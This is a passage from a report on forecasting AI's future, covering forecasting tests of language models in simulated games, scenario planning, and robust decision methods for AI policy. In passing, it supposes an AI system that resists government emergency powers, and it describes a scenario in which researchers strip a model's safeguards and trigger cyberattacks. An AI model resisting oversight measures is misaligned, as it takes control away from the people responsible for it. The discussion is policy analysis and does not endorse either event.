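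In their first, small causal tests, Lee, Merrill and Karger switched one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine AI models made modestly better forecasts when given information about the change. The researchers present this as a demonstration rather than a full test.

In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, also in *ForecastBench-Sim*, replaying each of eight games 1,000 times from turn 60. If a civilisation lost its capital in 620 of the replays, the right forecast was 62%, so the researchers could score forecasts against that figure instead of a single yes-or-no outcome. The researchers told 24 models one true fact about each game's future and asked them to forecast again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction about nine times in ten, but by the wrong amount. Their final answers were typically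 about 34 percentage points from the right figure. Using the average from other games and ignoring the new fact would have left them about 25 points off.

The November study used a disease simulator instead of Freeciv for its causal questions. Models forecast infections after 25%, 50% or 90% of a population received a vaccine. All 23 models in the comparison beat a rule that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. But an epidemic follows a few well-known equations, so the effects of a vaccine are easier to forecast than those of an AI law.

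These results probably understate what AI can do. The researchers mostly ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, without the tools that companies build around their best forecasters. The models also saw only a written report, while the right answers depended on everything in the saved game. Even if the results were better, the game would still differ greatly from the world. Freeciv has a fixed list of technologies and rules that a forecaster can read, so Popper's problem of discoveries nobody has yet made does not arise.

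### From months to decades

People could find the best forecasters on questions about next month and ask them about 2060 if short-range skill carried over, but simulated worlds give some reason to doubt that it does. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports that more capable models forecast Freeciv better 30 turns ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. At 210 turns the correlation was −0.42, so the more capable models tended to do worse. On records of measles in the United States before the vaccine, the correlation fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks.

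Merrill and colleagues attribute this to quantities that grow faster and faster and then stop. The more capable models recognised the growth and extended it further, so their forecasts were further off when the trend broke. On artificial data that grew in a straight line before breaking, the more capable models did better than the weaker ones. Premise 3 predicts roughly this kind of trend for AI, one that accelerates and may suddenly change, so it would be worrying if more capable models generally did worse on such trends.

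The November study, however, looked up to 150 turns ahead and found that more capable models did better at every distance. It also found that the models' upper estimates were usually too low. At 150 turns, more than half the results exceeded a level that the models had given them only a 25% chance of exceeding. The two studies used different games, questions and horizons, and it is unclear which of these differences matters.

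The evidence about people is even thinner. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their views about long-run risk, perhaps partly because more and less worried forecasters gave similar answers to short-run questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If both groups expect much the same by next year, we cannot tell from next year's results which group to trust about 2100.

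Tetlock's nuclear specialists showed real skill in forecasting 25 years ahead, but that skill came from knowing their subject, and they had not been selected for short-range accuracy. When the tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute can check whether people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight, and whether the most accurate people differ from the other forecasters in their views about the rest of the century.

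## Scenario planning and decisions that hold up across futures

Governments have to make decisions about AI well before anyone can check which forecasters are accurate over decades. Scenario planning lets them prepare without first agreeing on probabilities. Planners describe several coherent possible futures, called scenarios, and work out how a decision would fare in each.

RAND, the American military and the French government began using scenario planning in the 1950s (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026, *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*). Herman Kahn, one of its pioneers at RAND, later helped draw up the 1967 list of likely inventions. Shell, the oil company, adopted the method in the late 1960s and coped well with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973, which made other companies curious. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American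 companies said they used it (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*).

An exercise usually goes like this:

1. Planners choose a decision and a period, such as which ports and railways to build for the next 30 years.
2. They list what could change the result and pick out the drivers that matter most and are hardest to predict.
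3. They combine different values of those drivers into a few futures. Two drivers with two values each give four.
4. They write a story of how each future comes about.
5. They try their plans in each future and note where the plans fail.
6. They name early signs that would show which future is approaching.

A useful early sign is likely in one future and unlikely in the others, as in a conditional tree, but scenario planning doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of the distant outcome.

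### Five scenarios for AI

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used scenario planning in *The future of AI*, which covers events up to April 2025 and looks ahead to the early 2030s. Its five scenarios differ in whether AI speeds up its own development by automating AI research, and in whether one developer or many competing ones control the most advanced systems.

| Scenario | What happens | Initial yearly growth in computing for the largest training run |
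|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications | 2.5-fold |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate, with capable AI agents that still need human oversight | 3-fold |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident sharply slows development | 3.25-fold |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete through state-backed projects | 3.25-fold |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research and goes far beyond human ability | 3.5-fold |

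The scenarios start out with fairly similar growth rates but differ much more in what AI companies get for their computing power, so the size of training runs would be a poor early sign of which scenario is coming.

Each scenario has two endings. In Plateau, progress flattens during 2026 and investment dries up. A fictional company, FrontierAI, then stakes its future on a training run five times larger than any public model's. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and people get time to adapt to the tools they already have. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model, and a group of researchers removes its safeguards, which sets off a wave of cyberattacks. Nobody in the story could tell in early 2027 which ending would follow, or whether strict rules on publishing powerful models would later look needless or overdue.

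To build the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions. One was whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast, and another was whether at least 20 countries and regions would agree to binding limits. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers discarded the sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these with a panel of 20 experts. They considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it.

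Some early evidence counts against the Plateau scenario. The Centre used RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, to illustrate how far AI could automate that research in each scenario. From a score of 0.75 in 2024, it assumed gains of about 0.05 to 0.1 a year if progress was gradual, and a score of 1.21 by the end of 2025 in Take-off. The actual score was 1.13. Plateau also has progress flattening by late 2026, but METR's time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months at that point. The Centre meant its figures only as illustrations, and RE-Bench results depend on how testers run the models. Still, a planner could reasonably move some effort away from Plateau, though a plateau might come later.

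### One detailed story or several

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* instead follows essentially one story in great detail. Anyone who writes such a story has to decide what each company and government does next, and may find that some steps do not fit together. The detail also gives graders dozens of claims to check. The Centre for Future Generations treated Kokotajlo's earlier essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as a source of factors to track, such as available computing power.

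But every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole story has only about a 12% chance. Readers tend to find detailed stories more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about the same break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though two events can never be more likely together than one of them alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

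With several scenarios, readers are less likely to mistake any one for a forecast, but the set can still mislead through what it omits. The Centre left out any future in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because, it says, misuse matters more for policy. A government that planned only with these scenarios would see the harms of open models more clearly than the benefits.

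The Centre also ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China before AI can automate AI research, which removes 128 of the 512 combinations. This seems too confident, because governments can race to build a technology that does not exist yet. Other omissions are harder to avoid. When DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released strong open models, the team was still writing and added a new version of a Take-off ending. Readers have to update the finished scenarios themselves for later developments.

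### Whether scenarios improve decisions

Much of the case for scenario planning rests on anecdotes like Shell's. A scenario about a deregulated global market helped persuade managers at the delivery company UPS to make a 2001 acquisition that brought it more than 3,500 shops. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* tells this story but acknowledges that there is almost no empirical evidence of how the method affects executives' judgment. The World Economic Forum (2023), which recommends the method, agrees that researchers have done surprisingly little to test its benefits. One study found that companies using scenarios grew faster and made higher profits, but successful companies may just be more likely to use them.

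Phadnis and colleagues ran one of the better tests, with people who do this kind of planning for a living. In day-long workshops at three American transport agencies, experts judged real investments over a 30-year horizon. Each expert first worked through one scenario with a small group, then heard how the investments had fared in the other scenarios.

Experts who used a single scenario tended to shift their judgments in the direction it favoured. At one agency, an ocean port, the experts changed 71% of their judgments after using one scenario. When they changed their judgment of an investment that was useful in their scenario, they moved in its favour 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgments. When the investment was wasteful in their scenario, they moved against it 69% of the time, compared with 53% overall. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within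 each type of organisation, so the experts had no good reason to think theirs was the most likely. People whose views on AI come mainly from one well-told story may be swayed in the same way.

Using several scenarios did not change the port experts' average confidence, which was 81% both before and after. In earlier experiments with students, business students became less sure of their estimates and psychology students became more sure. But the 27 experts at a federal agency became more willing to keep options open. The share of their recommendations that favoured committing to specific projects, the least flexible choice on offer, fell from 65% to 50%.

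The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. We also don't know whether the flexible choices were better.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts directly. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of possibilities. The researchers attributed this largely to closer attention to the worst cases. So there is fair evidence that scenarios change what people choose, but hardly any that using them leaves people better off.

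Good scenarios can also fail because an organisation's leaders don't accept them. In 2005 the director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a 20-year strategy, and a planning team wrote three scenarios that treated commercial spaceflight as a serious possibility. Many of the centre's leaders thought crewed commercial flights were unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote alternatives closer to what the centre already did. SpaceX flew NASA astronauts to the space station in 2020. Chermack and colleagues, who describe the case, add that the discussions eventually helped change the centre's strategy, though this account comes from someone who had worked at NASA for more than three decades. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* finds a similar problem in environmental policy, where even well-made scenarios may have no effect if key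 people do not support them.

### Testing policies against many futures

People can keep only a few stories in mind, but a computer can run a policy through thousands of futures. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making around 2000 to take advantage of this. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says that its purpose is to produce better decisions, not better predictions. The method has four steps, which planners repeat as often as they need to:

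1. Propose one or more policies.
2. Run each policy through many futures, varying everything that is uncertain.
3. Find the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. Revise the policies to deal with those conditions, and run them again.

The last step can produce new options. For example, planners comparing flood walls might find a better layout by studying how the first designs fail, as the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* points out.

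Suppose a government is choosing an AI policy. Policy A promotes AI with few safeguards, and Policy B imposes strict limits at once. AI progress may be slow, fast but well managed, or fast and disruptive. When the government tests A, it finds that A fails badly in the disruptive future. It therefore designs Policy C, which still promotes AI but also pays for monitoring and emergency powers. The payoffs are invented:

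| Policy | Slow | Fast, managed | Fast, disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | −10 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 3 |

A policy's regret in a given future is the difference between the best payoff available in that future and the policy's own payoff. In the slow future, for example, A has the best payoff, 10, and C's payoff is 7, so C's regret is 3.

| Policy | Slow | Fast, managed | Fast, disruptive | Maximum regret |
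|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

C is the robust choice by this measure because it is never more than 3 short of the best policy, though it is the best in only one of the three futures.

Probabilities can still help to show what someone would have to believe to prefer another policy. Let p be the chance of the slow future, and suppose the two fast futures are equally likely. The expected values of A and C are:

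A: 10p − 3(1 − p) = 13p − 3

C: 7p + 4.5(1 − p) = 2.5p + 4.5

A comes out ahead only if p is above 7.5/10.5, or about 71%. By a similar calculation, B comes out ahead of C only if p is below about 17%. An official who gives slow progress a 30% chance and a colleague who gives it 60% can therefore both support C without settling their disagreement.

Real applications are much larger. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early one, in which Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax. They simulated a varied population of energy users and chose 1,611 combinations of uncertain values to represent the full range. They then identified the five quantities that mattered most and compared the policies' regrets. A tax with subsidies could beat a tax alone if users had different preferences and either the technology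 improved as more people adopted it or users learned about it by trying it. The tax with subsidies was preferable when such departures from standard economics and severe climate damage were each at least moderately probable. Analysts finish by searching the combinations they left out for cases that would overturn the result.

Nobody has a comparably tested model of a world with general AI. A computer could vary the payoffs in the AI example thousands of times, but if the model left out something important, such as an AI system that resists the emergency powers, every run would share the mistake.

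### Plans with triggers

A government can also adopt an adaptive plan, which sets out what to do now, what signs to watch for, and what to do if they appear. Suppose it starts with Policy A and switches to B if it sees signs of fast progress, and that switching reduces the value of the outcome by 1. If the signs never appear in the slow future and always appear in time in the other two, the plan's outcomes in the three futures are worth 10, 4 and 5. Its maximum regret is 2, which is lower than C's.

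The result depends heavily on how reliable the warning is. If the signs come too late in the disruptive future, the government gets A's payoff of −10. The warning has to come in time in at least 87% of cases to keep the plan's average regret in that future below 3. False alarms matter less, because the plan can still beat C if they occur in up to a third of slow futures.

In RAND's 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of general AI to structure scenarios instead of picking the most likely date and planning around it. They point out that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. For AI, they would choose scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and have not been adequately prepared for, including some in which general AI comes soon.

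They also want governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Their two examples are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If recent trends in METR's time horizon and in Anthropic's own use of AI continue, both could plausibly happen during 2027.

Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, if the government has already built a way to deliver it. They would continue support for research and training regardless of the forecasts.

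They advise against tying a fixed response to any of these signs, because a threshold is hard to define in advance and people argue about its meaning once AI crosses it. AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that people expected to last for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically. But this history also supports committing to responses in advance. If officials tend to explain away each milestone, a trigger that only obliges them to hold another discussion may achieve very little. A reasonable compromise would be to fix a few modest responses in advance, such as an outside safety test, and leave larger ones open.

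A bigger problem is that a government may not have time to respond. Expanding unemployment insurance or retraining can take years of legislative and administrative work. At its latest pace, METR's time horizon would become about a thousand times as long in three years. That trend may not last, but Sarma and colleagues warn that many of the preparations they propose may not be ready if general AI arrives by 2029, as some company leaders expect. They conclude that governments should start now and prioritize whatever they can do quickly.

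Starting early also has drawbacks. Hasty regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and money spent on a remote danger is not available for present ones. Sarma and colleagues note that, without a limit, the threat of catastrophe could justify almost any amount of precaution. They therefore favour measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. These measures are sensible, but choosing them is easy. Delaying the most advanced AI is a harder choice because it would be valuable in some futures and harmful in others, and better testing would not remove the need to decide.

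### Hidden probabilities and too much caution

Critics object that robust methods bring probabilities back in through the choice of futures. Leaving a future out has the same effect as giving it no chance of happening. If the government had left out the disruptive future, A's maximum regret would have been 2 and C's would still have been 3, so A would have been the robust choice.

Some planners instead count the futures in which a policy does acceptably well, but that gives every future on the list equal weight. Suppose any payoff of at least 4 is acceptable. A, B and C then each succeed in two futures out of three. If someone splits the slow future into one with a recession and one without, and the payoffs stay the same, A and C succeed in three out of four and B in only two, even though only the list has changed.

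The other common complaint is that robustness can be too cautious. Suppose there were good evidence that the slow future had an 80% chance, the managed one 19% and the disruptive one 1%. A's expected value would be about 8.7 and C's about 6.8, yet a government that minimised its maximum regret would still choose C. Lempert and other developers of the method accept that people should maximise expected value when they know the probabilities well. They recommend robustness when the evidence is too weak for that, but there is no clear point at which it becomes too weak.

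### Good enough for most of the committee

Mogensen and Thorstad defend a version of the method that avoids some of these problems. It builds on robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011, *What Makes A Good Decision?*).

Mogensen and Thorstad apply this to a range of probabilities, again pictured as a committee. The maximality rule can leave a policy permissible because a single member favours it, but under robust satisficing the winner is the policy that the largest share of members find acceptable. In the AI example, suppose the committee includes every possible way of dividing 100% among the three futures, all with equal weight:

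| Policy | Best expected value | Expected value of at least 4 | Expected value of at least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% of members | 30% | 8% |
| B | 28% | 67% | 0% |
| C | 61% | 92% | practically 0% |

If 4 is good enough, C wins easily, even though 8% of the committee find it unacceptable. This partly answers the charge of excessive caution, since it shows that a single pessimist doesn't decide the outcome.

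But giving the members equal weight seems to treat the weights as probabilities. Averaged over the committee, each future has a one-in-three chance, so the government could apparently have started with those figures. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one member is right and nobody knows which. On the view they have in mind, the evidence supports the committee's whole range of opinion and no member has the correct answer, so the weights only measure how widely acceptable a policy is.

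They are not sure how persuasive this reply is. Researchers who use robust decision making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists. The reply also fails for planners who count futures directly, because exactly one future will happen. Equal weights are hard to justify too, because anyone who thinks a few members hold absurd opinions would want to give those members less weight.

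Robust satisficing has a clearer advantage over choosing the option that the most members think best. C is best for 61% of the committee. If the government listed three slightly different versions of C, and each was narrowly the best for a third of those members, each version would have about 20% and B would win with 28%. Similar candidates can split the vote in elections in the same way. Approval voting avoids this by letting people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Robust satisficing avoids it for the same reason, because about 92% of members would still accept each version of C.

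Mogensen and Thorstad reject regret as the test of what is acceptable, although many users of robust decision making rely on it. Suppose the government also considers Policy D, an emergency programme with payoffs of −10, 0 and 15 in the three futures. Its maximum regret is 20, so nobody who cares about regret would choose it. But D raises the best payoff in the disruptive future from 6 to 15, which increases C's maximum regret to 12 and B's to only 9. The government would then switch from C to B because of a policy it had rejected. With a fixed threshold of 4, adding D would leave the support for C and B unchanged.

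A fixed threshold also makes more sense than regret for catastrophes. If every available policy led to human extinction in some future, they would all have zero regret in that future, but the outcome would still be unacceptable. Defenders of the regret measure reply that officials want to avoid choices that will look foolish compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think this matters much less than avoiding a choice that depends on irrelevant options.

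They do not claim to have shown that robust satisficing is the best rule. Other voting methods might do better than approval voting, and the policies in question are too recent for anyone to know their long-run results. The rule also leaves the government to decide what counts as good enough. The committee chooses C by a wide margin when the threshold is 4, but at 7 it chooses A, the policy with the worst possible outcome, because only A offers any real chance of doing that well.
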